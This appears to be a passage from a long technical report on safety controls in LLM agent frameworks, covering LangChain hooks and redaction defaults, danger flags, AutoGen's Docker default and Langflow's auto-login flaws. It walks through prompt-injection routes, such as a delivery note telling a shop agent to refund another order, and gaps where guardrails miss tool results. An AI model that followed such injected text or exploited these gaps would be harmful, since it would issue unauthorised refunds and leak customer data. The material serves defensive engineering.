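LangChain has moved towards requiring evidence for vulnerability reports. A rewrite of its security policy, open in February 2026, proposed refusing all AI-generated reports. Its Intigriti rules are milder and exclude mainly AI-generated reports unless someone has validated them by hand and supplied a working demonstration. An outright ban would have been hard to defend because LangChain's own threat models come from AI agents.

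In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to AI-written security changes once people submit them. They started with 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, in 2,807 GitHub repositories of all kinds with more than 100 stars. A keyword search reduced these to 1,047, and a language model then judged 675 of them to be about security. The keywords included "crash" and "race", so some of the 675 may be closer to ordinary bug fixes.

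Two of the researchers labelled a sample of the 675 pull requests by hand. They report their agreement as 0.79 in one place in the paper and 0.62 in another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it is a little uncertain which pull requests belong in the dataset. All the pull requests date from before August 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

Maintainers merged 354 of the 675 pull requests (52%) and closed 219 without merging, while 102 were still open. Acceptance ranged from 85% for OpenAI's Codex to 39% for GitHub's Copilot, although the agents worked on different projects and tasks. Contributors with a good record in a project were more likely to get a change merged. Pull requests that included test code were less likely to be merged, even after the researchers controlled for size. The researchers suggest that the AI-written tests were unconvincing, which is plausible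 but unverified.

Decisions were usually quick. The median time to close was 0.9 days for pull requests whose commit messages explained both the change and the reason for it, and 1.5 days for those with poorer messages. The means were over four days in both groups, so a minority took much longer. Decisions tended to take longer in popular projects and where automated checks were slow.

The largest category of rejected pull requests, at 38.8%, was those that maintainers closed without explanation. Another 12.3% were closed for inactivity, like the sandbox requests that a bot closed on LangChain's tracker. Bugs or broken interfaces accounted for 10.5%. Explicit distrust of AI-written code accounted for only 1.8%, or four pull requests, though it could also have caused some of the unexplained rejections.

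Rabbi and colleagues did not compare these results with human-written security changes in the same repositories. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) describes a planned study that would collect both.

### Does public review make safety features better?

Reviewers of the draft deepagents threat model told Kennedy that it showed the local shell as a standard part of the system, although the shell is off by default. One asked whether the protections it listed against dangerous shell commands existed only in a separate server component, and not in the library or the command-line program. Another explained that "virtual mode", which the draft treated as a way of confining file access, "wasn't really done for security purposes". Developers who believed the draft might have relied on protections they didn't have.

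These reviewers knew the code because they worked on it. They could have made the same corrections in a private document, so the episode mostly shows the value of informed review. But because the discussion was public, outsiders could also learn from it that virtual mode is a poor security boundary.

An incorrect comment about security also stayed in LangChain's public code for months. When the maintainers reverted the Jinja2 restriction, they left a comment stating that the sandbox blocked all access to attributes and methods, which was no longer true. A contributor corrected the comment with help from AI tools in February 2026, in LangChain's *fix(core): correct misleading jinja2 sandboxing comment*, and warned that the old wording could lead developers to trust templates they shouldn't. Two months later, Yurtsev raised much the same concern about Kennedy's draft.

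The November fix had a more serious gap. Yurtsev had added the f-string checks to LangChain's main template class, but DictPromptTemplate and ImagePromptTemplate could still accept unsafe templates, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2563* (2026). The checks also missed placeholders nested inside formatting instructions, though this was less dangerous because it usually caused only an error. GitLab's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026) dates the advisory for these gaps to 8 April 2026, the day before Kennedy opened #36642.

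Reviewers had reason to check ImagePromptTemplate because it had already received a CVE through huntr for a different flaw, which let attackers read files from the host machine. A second reviewer in November might have asked which other classes accept templates. Although the code was public, the gap remained in every release for the next four and a half months, until the April fix.

Rabbi and colleagues offer a broader test. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness, on each repository before and after the proposed change. Their figures for the five agents can be combined by outcome:

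| Outcome | Pull requests | With at least one new Semgrep warning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14% |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 | 13% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 24% |

Merged and rejected changes were almost equally likely to have warnings, which suggests that reviewers weren't catching these weaknesses. Semgrep raises false alarms, so reviewers may have correctly ignored some warnings. They also rejected the pull request with the most warnings, 109. Still, about one in seven of the merged changes, which were meant to improve security, introduced something that a free scanner would have flagged.

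## Where guardrails attach in the code and what they can inspect

A guardrail can check only the text that passes through the point where a developer attaches it. In 2022, a LangChain developer attached one by creating a separate moderation chain. In an example from LangChain's old JavaScript documentation, the code passes the user's text to that chain and waits for the result before doing anything else. This suits a fixed sequence of steps, because the developer writes every step and can put a check between any two.

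Moderation chains suit agents badly because the developer calls the agent once and the framework runs the whole loop. A chain placed before the agent can inspect the user's message, and one placed after it can inspect the final reply, but neither can inspect data the agent fetches in between, such as an order record.

LangChain's maintainers dealt with this by adding middleware, which attaches code to hooks inside the loop. LangChain now has six hooks. The commit message in SemanticDiff's *feat(langchain): middleware support in `create_agent` (#32828)* describes an early version with three: one before the model, one after it, and one for changing the request to the model.

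### LangChain's hooks in order

The table follows LangChain's *Custom middleware*, with the hooks in the order in which an agent reaches them.

| Hook | When it runs | What the code receives | What the code can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| before_agent | Once, before the loop starts | The conversation so far | Add a message, or end the run |
| before_model | Before every model call | The conversation, including new tool results | Rewrite messages, or end the run |
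| wrap_model_call | Around every model call | The whole request: messages, standing instructions, available tools and choice of model | Change the request, skip the call, repeat it, or change the response |
| after_model | After every model response | The conversation, plus any tool calls the model has just requested | Rewrite the response, end the run, or pause for a person |
| wrap_tool_call | Around every tool call | The tool's name and inputs, then its result | Refuse the call, change it, repeat it, or change the result |
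| after_agent | Once, after the loop ends | The conversation and the final answer | Replace the answer |

The before-agent hook is for checks that need to happen only once, such as whether the user has logged in. LangChain's example is a filter that refuses requests containing "hack", "exploit" or "malware". The filter checks only the first message in the conversation, so if the application keeps a history, a banned word in the user's second message gets through.

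The before-model hook runs again after each round of tool calls, so code there can check the tool results before the model reads them. The hook around the model call can also remove tools from the request. For example, a shop could withhold the refund tool until a customer has logged in, and the model would not receive a description of it before then.

After the model responds, middleware can inspect all the requested tool calls before any of them runs. The hook around each tool call then gives the closest control over a single action, because the function runs only if the middleware allows it.

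The after-agent hook runs too late to prevent any action, so it can keep a nasty message from reaching the customer but can't reverse a refund. In LangChain's example, the code sends the final answer to a second model, which must reply "SAFE" or "UNSAFE", and replaces the answer with a refusal if the reply contains "UNSAFE".

When a developer lists several pieces of middleware, LangChain runs their "before" hooks in list order and their "after" hooks in reverse, while the first item wraps around all the others. Web servers treat middleware the same way, as LangChain noted when it announced the feature. The reversal is easy to forget, and LangChain's own guardrails guide describes stacked guardrails simply as executing in order.

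Suppose a developer lists redaction first and OpenAI's moderation second, and sets both to check input and output. The redaction code removes email addresses from the input before it goes to OpenAI. The order reverses for output, so OpenAI receives the model's reply with any email addresses still in it. Swapping the two entries would expose addresses in the input instead. The developer needs two redaction entries, one for input at the top of the list and one for output at the bottom.

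### One refund under two arrangements

Take the shop's assistant and the missing parcel again. This time somebody has typed a threat into the order's delivery note.

The shop uses the moderation middleware from LangChain's *OpenAI middleware integration*, which sends text to OpenAI's moderation service. With a check on user input only, the request goes like this:

1. Before the first model call, the middleware sends the customer's message for classification. It is harmless and passes.
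2. The model requests the order look-up, and the program runs it.
3. The before-model hook runs again, but the middleware ignores tool results, so the model reads the order record with the threat in it.
4. The model requests the refund, and the program issues it.
5. The model writes its answer. If it quotes the delivery note, the customer reads the threat.

The shop could instead check input, tool results and output. The middleware handles the first two in the same before-model hook, according to Supermodel's copy of the source code, and checks output after the model responds. The difference in coverage is large:

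| Text | Input check only | Input, tool results and output |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Checked | Checked |
| Model's request for the look-up | Not checked | Any accompanying text checked |
| Order record, with the delivery note | Not checked | Checked |
| Model's request for the refund | Not checked | Any accompanying text checked |
| Refund confirmation | Not checked | Checked |
| Final answer | Not checked | Checked |

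Under the fuller arrangement, moderation should flag the order record before the model requests a refund. Unless configured otherwise, the middleware then ends the run with an apology saying that the request was flagged, and a customer who did nothing wrong gets no refund. Anyone who can write in a delivery note could therefore stop the assistant from handling that order.

The middleware can also replace the flagged text with a fixed message and continue, although the model may then lose the order details it needs. Or it can raise an error, which is more work for the developer but lets the shop pass the case to its staff. For tool results, raising an error seems the best of the three options.

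Ending the run fixes a weakness in Chase's original chain, which could pass its replacement sentence to the model as if the user had written it.

Neither arrangement would do much to stop a politely worded prompt injection. A delivery note that instructs the agent to refund some other order contains nothing hateful or violent for a moderation model to flag. Adding checkpoints doesn't help if their classifiers don't test for prompt injection.

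### How human approval works

Human approval would still pause that refund, however polite the text. It was one of the first three pieces of middleware that LangChain released, and it used the after-model hook, according to LangChain's *Agent Middleware*. The current process in LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, which covers the JavaScript version, has five steps:

1. The developer lists the tools that need approval and the decisions a reviewer may make about each. The developer can add a condition, such as pausing only refunds above £50.
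2. The model requests a tool call, and the middleware compares it with the list.
3. If the call needs approval, the middleware pauses the run. LangGraph, LangChain's lower-level framework, saves the conversation and the pending call.
4. A person approves the call, edits its inputs, rejects it with an explanation, or supplies a result in place of the tool.
5. The application resumes the run with that decision, using an identifier to find the saved conversation.

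The saved state lets a reviewer take an hour or a weekend to respond without occupying the program. Developers choose where to store it. LangChain suggests memory for testing and a database for real use, since a program loses anything in memory when it restarts.

Supplying a result is meant for tools that ask the user a question, and LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action. If a reviewer typed "no, don't refund this" as a result, the model would receive it as the output of a successful refund call and might well tell the customer that the money was on its way.

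Conditions are riskier because the middleware tests them again when the run resumes. If the call no longer meets the condition, the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call. For example, suppose a shop requires approval only outside office hours, which start at 9:00. If the agent requests a refund at 8:50 and the reviewer rejects it at 9:05, the refund still goes through. LangChain documents this surprising behavior and tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

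LangChain's sample condition for file access also has a gap. It skips approval when a path begins with the workspace folder's name, but such a path can still lead outside the folder by using `..`. Unless the file tool checks the path itself, the agent could write outside the workspace without approval.

When a model requests several actions at once, LangChain by default puts them in one batch, and the application must return the reviewer's decisions in the same order. A newer mode pauses each call separately and matches each decision to its call by identifier. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. In this mode, a reviewer who edits a call can't switch it to a different tool, and the new inputs must fit the tool's expected format. In a draft threat model for the Python version, Kennedy had noted that no such check existed.

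After a reviewer edits a tool call in this mode, the model gets a note that the change was deliberate and that it should not repeat the original call. LangChain still advises small edits, because a large one may lead the model to run the tool again.

### Two other designs

The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building agents, and LangChain4j is a framework for Java developers. Both offer checks on input, output and tools, but the two attach these checks in different places.

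| | LangChain | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangChain4j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer attaches checks | A list of middleware on the agent | An agent or a single tool | A method, a class, or the code that builds the service |
| User input | Before the agent or before each model call | First agent only | Just before the model call, after any document search |
| Tool calls and results | Around each call, or before the next model call | On tools with their own guardrail | Before and after the tool runs |
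| Final answer | After the agent finishes | Last agent only | After all tool calls |
| When the final answer fails | The developer decides | An error stops the run | An error, a rewrite or another attempt by the model |

When several agents work together, OpenAI's SDK runs input guardrails only for the first one. If a shop's front-desk agent hands a refund request to a specialist agent, an input guardrail on the specialist won't run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends putting checks next to the tool that has the side effect.

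Tool guardrails cover functions that the developer defines, but not the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer or editing files, as OpenAI explains in its guide to the JavaScript version. They also don't cover handoffs between agents, according to the guide's Japanese edition. Shell commands are among the actions that most need a check, so developers should require approval for them instead.

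Approval in the SDK works much as it does in LangChain. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, and a call to it produces a list of pending decisions and a saved state from which the run can resume. The sample code prints the name of each pending call and then approves it without asking anyone. This is a reasonable way to demonstrate the functions, but a developer who copies the code unchanged will have no human review of those calls.

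LangChain4j puts more emphasis on getting a usable answer. If an output check fails, it can call the model again with the same prompt or with an added instruction about what went wrong. It allows one retry by default, and the developer can change the limit. Retrying helps with a badly formatted reply but is less helpful for a harmful action, because the output checks run only after all the tools have finished.

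In LangChain4j, one type of tool guardrail can reject or rewrite the inputs the model generates for a tool, and another can do the same to the tool's result before it reaches the model. An ordinary failure goes back to the model as a tool error, so the agent can try something else, while a fatal one stops the request. LangChain4j's guardrails came from an extension for Quarkus, a Java application framework, and Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails* documents similar checks there. LangChain4j still labels its guardrails experimental.

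LangChain4j doesn't combine guardrails set in different places. If a developer puts a prompt injection check on a whole class and then a length check on one method, that method loses the injection check. This wouldn't be obvious to a reviewer from the new line of code.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has also moved towards hooks. In *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, AWS acknowledges that its model-level guardrails don't reach the data agents exchange with tools, and shows developers how to add three checkpoints with hooks.

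### Before the model or alongside it

A check on user input can finish before the model starts or run at the same time. LangChain's "before" hooks and LangChain4j's input guardrails finish first, so a failed check prevents the model call. The OpenAI Agents SDK runs input guardrails in parallel with the model unless the developer changes a setting.

When a check and the model run at the same time, the user waits only for the slower of the two. If the check takes 0.5 seconds and the model takes 2 seconds, running them together takes 2 seconds instead of 2.5. For a keyword filter that takes less than a millisecond, the time saved is negligible.

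The drawback, OpenAI warns, is that the model may already have used tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) or run tools by the time a guardrail stops it. An agent that answers questions about opening hours would waste only a fraction of a penny, but the shop's assistant may already have issued a refund. OpenAI recommends waiting for the check when the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, which seems right for any agent with a tool that spends money, sends messages or deletes things.

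Developers can avoid this risk and keep most of the speed by letting the model run but holding back its output until the check passes. OpenAI now lets developers request moderation scores for both the prompt and the reply in the same call that generates the text. The model still generates its reply as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to look at the scores before showing the reply to anyone or acting on it. This works for tool calls too, because a tool call can't do any harm until it is executed.

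Output checks have a similar problem when an application streams its replies, showing the text as the model produces it, because a check at the end would come after the user has read the reply. LangChain4j holds the whole reply until its guardrails pass, which is safe but defeats much of the purpose of streaming. LangChain's personal-data middleware can instead hold back only the last 128 characters and search them together with each new piece of text, which catches a card number split across two pieces. But if a developer adds a pattern that matches something longer than 128 characters, the beginning can reach the user before the middleware recognises it.

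### Fixed rules and model-based checks

LangChain4j includes both a pattern-based and a model-based guardrail against prompt injection. The pattern-based guardrail looks for typical phrasings, such as attempts to override the standing instructions, and uses no outside service. The model-based guardrail sends a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the message tries to override the assistant's instructions, and rejects the message if any answer reaches a threshold.

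A developer can find out why a pattern blocked a message, but patterns match only wording. LangChain's sample filter would refuse a question about how to remove malware. It would also refuse one about a garden shack, because it looks for "hack" anywhere in the text, even inside other words. Someone could easily ask for help with a break-in without using any of the three banned words.

A model can tell these cases apart most of the time, but it adds delay, cost, and new ways to fail. It may misjudge a message, or an attacker may write text that manipulates both the checking model and the main one. In LangChain's SAFE-or-UNSAFE example, any reply that doesn't contain "UNSAFE" counts as a pass, even if the checking model failed to follow the instruction.

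Model-based checks also depend on a service that can go down. By default, OpenAI's separate guardrails library treats a check that fails to run as if it had found nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", although it lets unchecked text through. A stricter mode raises an error instead. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to refuse the action if a review times out.

The code around the model can contain errors even when the model's output is correct. A sample guardrail in OpenAI's JavaScript guide is meant to stop customers from using a support agent for maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it would let homework through and block ordinary support questions. The equivalent sample in *Guardrails and human review* is correct. A developer would find this mistake by testing one homework question and one support question.

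Most applications should probably use both rules and language-model checks, with the rules first. LangChain4j recommends putting checks that need more computation towards the end of the list, so that they don't run on messages that a simple pattern has already stopped. Rules work better for anything with a definite format, such as a card number, and for limits on tools, such as a maximum refund, which code can enforce by comparing two numbers.

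### Why hooks are easier to accept than a content policy

Hooks are useful even to developers who aren't interested in moderation. Of the three pieces of middleware in LangChain's first release, only human approval was a safety feature. The other two shortened long conversations and reduced the cost of repeated prompts. According to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, the new design also simplified LangChain's agent code, which had accumulated too many interdependent parameters. Maintainers could justify the work by these other benefits, without anyone having to agree on what an agent should refuse to say.

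A built-in content policy would require that agreement, and Apache Camel's *LangChain4j Agent* shows how hard it would be to reach. Camel is a Java tool for connecting business systems, and its maintainers have built ready-made guardrails on top of LangChain4j. The standard input checks include one that blocks any message containing personal data, such as an email address or phone number. That check might suit a public quiz, but at the online shop it would turn away a customer who gave an email address so that staff could find the order.

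A maintainer who shipped a single content policy for everyone would get complaints from the developers it inconvenienced and would have to keep the rules up to date in many languages. A hook lets companies that already maintain a policy supply it themselves. NVIDIA's middleware applies rules from a developer's configuration folder, and Microsoft's connects LangChain agents to its Azure moderation service. Neither company needs LangChain's maintainers to agree with its definition of harmful content.

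This explanation is partly guesswork, since the maintainers present middleware in their announcement as a way to make agents more flexible and don't compare it with a built-in policy. But it fits what they built. Even the OpenAI moderation middleware is in a package for OpenAI's products, where a developer using another company's models may never see it.

Developers who use hooks still have to make the harder decisions: which text to check, what counts as harmful, how to handle false alarms, and whether to continue when the checking service is down. LangChain can pause the agent for approval, but the shop has to find a reviewer who knows enough to reject a bad refund and has time to read the request.

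## What is switched on by default

Developers who leave those decisions alone get the framework's defaults, which determine whether a feature runs, which data it covers, and what it does when it finds a match. A feature can be strict in one respect and lax in another. For example, a filter might block every card number it finds but check only what the customer types, so it would miss the numbers in an order history.

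### One email address by three routes

LangChain's personal-data middleware does nothing until a developer adds it to an agent. The developer must also name the kind of data, because each entry covers one kind, and an entry for email addresses ignores card numbers. From then on the defaults in LangChain's guardrails guide apply, and LangChain's JavaScript version has the same ones:

| Decision | Default |
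|---|---|
| Check user messages before the model call | Yes |
| Check the model's replies | No |
| Check tool results | No |
| Action on a match | Replace the item with a label, such as [REDACTED_EMAIL] |

Suppose the online shop adds the middleware for email addresses and changes nothing else. A customer called Ana asks about a parcel, and her address takes three routes through the agent:

1. **Ana's message.** She types her address along with the order number. The middleware replaces the address with the label, so the company that provides the model never receives it.
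2. **The order record.** The model requests the look-up, and the record that comes back contains Ana's address. The middleware ignores tool results, so the model provider now receives the address in full.
3. **The reply.** The model writes that a confirmation went to Ana's address, and spells it out. The middleware ignores replies too, so the address appears in the chat.

The last step is harmless if the person in the chat is Ana, but anyone else who typed her order number learns her address. The default settings hide some addresses from the model provider but don't stop one customer from seeing another's data, which for most shops would be the worse leak.

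Two more settings close these gaps, one for replies and one for tool results. Since version 1.3.2 of the langchain package, the reply setting also redacts what the agent streams to the application while it works, including tool inputs and outputs. LangChain suggests the middleware for customer service agents that need to clean up their logs, but under the defaults a log that includes tool results will still contain addresses. None of the guide's sample code turns on the setting for tool results.

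One decent reason to leave redaction off by default is that an agent can't send a confirmation to an email address that has been replaced with a label. In LangChain's main example, a developer gives the agent an email tool but also redacts email addresses from user messages, so the agent would have to find the recipient's address somewhere else, such as in a customer record. That works only because the middleware doesn't redact tool results.

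The default action, redaction, is also mild. It lets the conversation carry on and alerts nobody, so the shop might take a while to work out why its assistant can no longer find orders by email address. A developer can instead choose blocking, which raises an error, or masking, which hides most of a card number but leaves the last four digits. A third option, hashing, turns an address into a code that is the same every time, so staff can tell that two messages came from one customer without reading the address.

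### Flags with "dangerous" in the name

For some components LangChain's maintainers have chosen a stricter default, in which the component refuses to work until a developer sets a flag to true. Three of these flags appear across many components:

| Flag | What LangChain refuses until a developer sets it | Original change |
|---|---|---|
| allow_dangerous_requests | Web requests made by a model through the requests tools | #18697, 7 March 2024 |
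| allow_dangerous_code | Creating certain agents that run Python written by a model | #22860, around June 2024 |
| allow_dangerous_deserialization | Loading saved data in Python's pickle format | #18696, probably March 2024 |

The first flag guards against SSRF (requests to private addresses), and the second guards against Python code supplied by an attacker. The third concerns pickle, a format for saving Python objects. Pickle files can contain code that runs when they are loaded.

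On the first flag, Eugene Yurtsev (2024) noted in *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool* that the documentation already described the tools as dangerous, and added that it was "not clear" whether an opt-in parameter was necessary. Yurtsev was more definite about the second in *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*, wanting to make it obvious that a few of the agents ran Python "under the hood". This is a good argument for a flag, because a developer who wants to ask questions about a spreadsheet may not guess that the agent answers them by writing and running programs. The change probably added the opt-in step whose absence had led to a CVE for the package.

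The flags also broke working code, sometimes even for developers who were willing to set them. The function that loads a saved chain ignored the new pickle flag, so developers could no longer load chains that used certain models, such as those from Databricks. LangChain's *Allow passing allow_dangerous_deserialization when loading LLM chain* fixed this by passing the flag along. The toolkits that call web services from an OpenAPI description, a machine-readable list of what a service can do, had the same problem with the requests flag. They couldn't make any requests until a contributor fixed them (Lee, *add allow_dangerous_requests for OpenAPI toolkits*).

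The pickle flag also had a gap. LangChain's connector for FAISS, a library for searching large collections of text by similarity, requires the flag when a developer loads a saved index from a folder. A second function in the connector loaded pickled data from memory without requiring the flag, so an attacker who controlled that data could run commands on the machine. GitLab's *CVE-2024-5998* (2024) lists every version before 0.2.4 as affected.

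How much protection a flag gives depends on what happens when a developer sets it. LangChain's reference entry for the `allow_dangerous_requests` flag on one of its document retrievers describes the flag as a way to make users acknowledge the risk. Developers are supposed to take precautions first, such as sending requests through a proxy that blocks internal addresses, but the code cannot check whether they have. A requests toolkit is useless if it can't make requests, so every developer who uses one will set the flag, whether or not they have taken precautions.

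GitLab's *CVE-2025-2828* (2025) may show the limits of this approach. It reports that the same requests toolkit could reach local addresses in version 0.0.27 of LangChain's community package, and it lists 0.0.28 as the fixed version without describing the fix. The fix may have been the flag itself, in which case a developer who sets the flag gets a toolkit that can reach every address the vulnerable version could.

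Tutorials matter because many developers will see the flag in somebody else's code. LangChain's reference page for the toolkit explains the danger, advises developers to control who can use the toolkit and what network access it has, and then tells them to set the flag to true to opt in. The error message for pickle files also names the flag to set and warns developers to trust the source of the file. But anyone who copies just the finished line of code doesn't get the explanation with it. There seems to be no survey of how many unofficial tutorials include the warning.

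### AutoGen's container

Microsoft chose a default for AutoGen that most developers could accept. AutoGen often pairs an assistant agent, which writes code, with a "user proxy" agent, which runs it. Until January 2024, the user proxy ran that code directly on the machine running AutoGen unless the developer specified otherwise.

In version 0.2.8, AutoGen began running code in a Docker container by default. Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024), published on 23 January, explains that new users in particular could easily overlook the risk of running code locally. AutoGen now starts a container, runs the code, and shuts the container down before the next round. Code execution itself stayed on by default.

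Microsoft called the Docker default a breaking change. If Docker isn't running, AutoGen stops with an error. Falling back to running the code locally would have kept old programs working, but it would have removed the protection from people who had never thought about it. Developers who get the error can start Docker, turn code execution off, or set `use_docker` to false, which an environment variable can do for all agents at once. Microsoft acknowledged that people trying AutoGen for the first time might not care about this protection, and deliberately made opting out easy.

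Many companies run their whole application inside a container on their production servers, and starting a second container from within the first usually requires elevated privileges. In a later post on AutoGen's GitHub page, *Add code interpreter tool to safely run untrusted code in wasm sandboxes*, a developer argued that these privileges can defeat the purpose of the sandbox. The developer was also promoting a rival sandbox, Capsule, but the objection is fair. Version 0.2.8 avoided the problem by not starting a new container when AutoGen was already inside one. But model-written code then shares a container with the application and any passwords or customer data stored there.

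The current default is harder to establish. Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executor* describes separate components for running commands in a Docker container and on the host machine, and a developer picks one by name. Two companies that sell computing services contradict each other. Runpod describes local execution as AutoGen's "permissive default", while Modal's *Best Code Execution Sandbox for AutoGen in 2026* refers to "the default Docker-based execution" and finds that inadequate as well. Both companies have an interest in making the default sound unsafe, and they may have different versions in mind. AG2's *Code execution*, the guide for a project that split off from AutoGen, offers the same two options and recommends local execution only for development and testing. A developer who isn't sure which version's default applies should name the Docker component.

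### Langflow's automatic login

When automatic login is on, Langflow signs in every visitor as the superuser, an administrator with full control, without asking for a password. This saves a minute or two on a laptop, but on a server that strangers can reach, it lets them do anything the owner can, including adding components that contain Python code.

Automatic login was already Langflow's default in May 2024, when its *Sign up and Sign in* presented the setting as a continuation of how Langflow had worked before version 0.5. It was still the default in version 1.12.8, released on 22 October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), a description in the 1.12.8 code said that the setting "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". Langflow's developers therefore knew that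 the setting was unsuitable for production but still left it on by default for production users.

They first tried several times to limit the damage. In June 2025 ogabrielluiz (2025) proposed always requiring a valid key or token. Version 1.5 required a key for API requests, which come from other programs. But a second setting let requests skip the check, and Langflow turned that setting on by default so that users wouldn't have to change existing workflows. The notice said the bypass would be removed in version 1.6. Version 1.13 still has it, now off by default, and Langflow's *API keys and authentication* says it will be removed in "a future release".

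IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, published two relevant bulletins in July 2026. The first, *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), describes a flaw in the web address that provided automatic login. Anyone who could reach it received an administrator's token that lasted 365 days. Langflow also accepted requests from any website by default, so a malicious page could have collected a token through the browser of anyone who opened it. IBM rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and listed version 1.10.1 as the fix.

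The second bulletin covers hard-coded credentials, which IBM (2026) lists as fixed in 1.10.2. Langflow had been creating an administrator account with a well-known username and password. According to Horizon3.ai's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, turning off automatic login was supposed to remove the account, but Langflow kept it if the account had a previous login on record. Automatic login created that record in normal use, so a server could still accept the default password after an operator turned the setting off.

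Turning off automatic login gave early operators less protection than they probably assumed. Even with authentication on, Langflow versions before 1.5.1 didn't check who owned a flow (a saved application) when somebody requested it, according to *CVE-2026-34046*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. At least one user also got poor advice about the setting. When the user reported a login loop on Docker, Dosu, the kind of support bot that closed LangChain's sandbox requests, recommended making sure that automatic login was enabled. Somebody then pointed the user to a fix on Langflow's GitHub page, due in version 1.0.16.

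None of the earlier fixes removed the underlying weakness. A server that signs visitors in automatically has to give sessions to people who haven't shown who they are, and shortening the session or removing a default password doesn't change that. Trent (2026) writes in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that the earlier fixes shortened the token's life but left the anonymous route open. Trent's blog is the only source for the change in token lifetime, but IBM's description of one October flaw as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control" supports the broader point that the weakness remained.

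Something similar happened with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to use outside tools. Langflow can offer a project's flows as MCP tools, and by default such a project had no authentication. The code that decided which projects needed a key left out that default value, so under some configurations Langflow treated anonymous callers as the superuser. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes this flaw, too, as an incomplete fix of an earlier flaw.

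On 28 October 2026, IBM published a bulletin on four more flaws in Langflow, including two rated 9.8 that attackers without an account could exploit. All four affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and IBM offered no workaround. The Hacker News pointed out that IBM also left unclear whether turning off automatic login made a server safe. Attackers had already exploited other Langflow flaws by then.

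Langflow 1.13.0, released six days before the bulletin, turns automatic login off by default in the official Python packages, tagged source archives and Docker images. The server will not start until the operator sets an administrator password other than the old default. The developers made the change in a commit that exists only for releases, so anyone who builds Langflow from the development branch may still get automatic login unless they turn it off by hand.

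Upgrading doesn't fully undo the old default:

- If an existing configuration file explicitly turns automatic login on, that setting overrides the new default.
- Sessions and keys that Langflow has already issued remain valid, so an intruder who obtained one before the upgrade may still be able to use it.
- The account that owns the existing flows has a password that Langflow generated and never showed to anyone. An operator who upgrades without first setting a new one can't sign in.

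To recover from a lockout, the operator has to temporarily turn automatic login back on, with the server restricted to trusted local access, and set a password. Langflow warns against deleting the account or the database instead.

By default, Langflow still accepts requests with credentials from any website, which its documentation warns can be a risk in production. Anyone can register an account through the API, although the account stays inactive until an administrator approves it. Version 1.13.0 also has a flaw that lets signed-in users access data they shouldn't. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), dated 3 December, lists the flaw and gives 1.13.1 as the fixed version.

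### Opt-in or opt-out

The case for opt-in is strongest for content checks, since no single content policy would suit every application. If these checks were on by default, developers whose applications need no moderation would also face the delays, fees and false alarms. A violence filter, for instance, would be a nuisance in a tool for summarising crime reports.

Changing a default later can disrupt existing users, as Databricks users found when LangChain's pickle flag stopped their chains from loading. Langflow's lockouts were worse, because the people locked out had only upgraded. A maintainer could reasonably conclude from these cases that a new protection should start switched off.

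The argument for making safety features opt-out is that, if most developers keep the defaults, an opt-in feature mainly protects people who already knew about the danger. Microsoft used this kind of reasoning for the Docker default. A beginner who doesn't realise that an agent runs code on their machine won't look for a setting that runs it elsewhere.

There seem to be no published figures on how often developers change these defaults in orchestration frameworks. Dai and colleagues counted safeguards in agent projects, but their count doesn't separate the safeguards that developers chose from those that came with a library. The data-frame agents on Hugging Face are only anecdotal evidence. Horizon3.ai's finding implies that some Langflow operators turned automatic login off, but doesn't show how many. A researcher could search public code for lines that set AutoGen's use_docker to false or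 one of LangChain's flags to true, but this would miss private code and anyone who used AutoGen's environment variable.

Complaints are a poor substitute for such figures because they are mostly about strict defaults. Developers file bug reports when a strict default breaks their programs, but nobody notices the problems with a lax default until a researcher or an attacker finds them. Maintainers who judged by their issue trackers would tend to think strict defaults were the main problem.

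For limits on action, opt-out seems right in most cases. Developers who didn't want AutoGen's container got one error message and had to change one setting, whereas a bad command on an unprotected machine could cause much more trouble. LangChain's maintainers eventually took the same view of their object loader. By default, it now rebuilds only objects from an allowlist and no longer fetches secrets from the environment, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373*. For moderation and redaction, opt-in is probably easier to defend, at least when deciding whether the feature runs.

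A developer who adds redaction for email addresses has already decided that addresses are sensitive, and may well assume that the middleware removes them everywhere. LangChain's maintainers could drop the defaults for the three routes and require the developer to choose whether to redact on each. That would take a few seconds, and a shop that needed addresses in its order records could still choose to keep them.

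Langflow 1.13 forces this kind of choice by not starting without a password. LangChain's danger flags also force a choice, but less successfully, because only one setting gives the developer a working component. With AutoGen's Docker setting, the agent can run code whichever option the developer picks, so the developer has some reason to think about the choice.

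## Moving dangerous components into a separate package

In July 2023, LangChain's maintainers moved the components that had received CVEs out of the main langchain package and into a new one, langchain_experimental, which developers had to install separately. The components still worked the same way, and the maintainers did not introduce danger flags until 2024.

### A calculator that ran Python

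LLMMathChain, one of LangChain's earliest components, existed because language models were bad at arithmetic. A sample prompt in LangChain's *LLM Math*, an old documentation page, begins by telling the model that it is GPT-3 and can't do maths. But GPT-3 could write short programs, so the chain worked like this:

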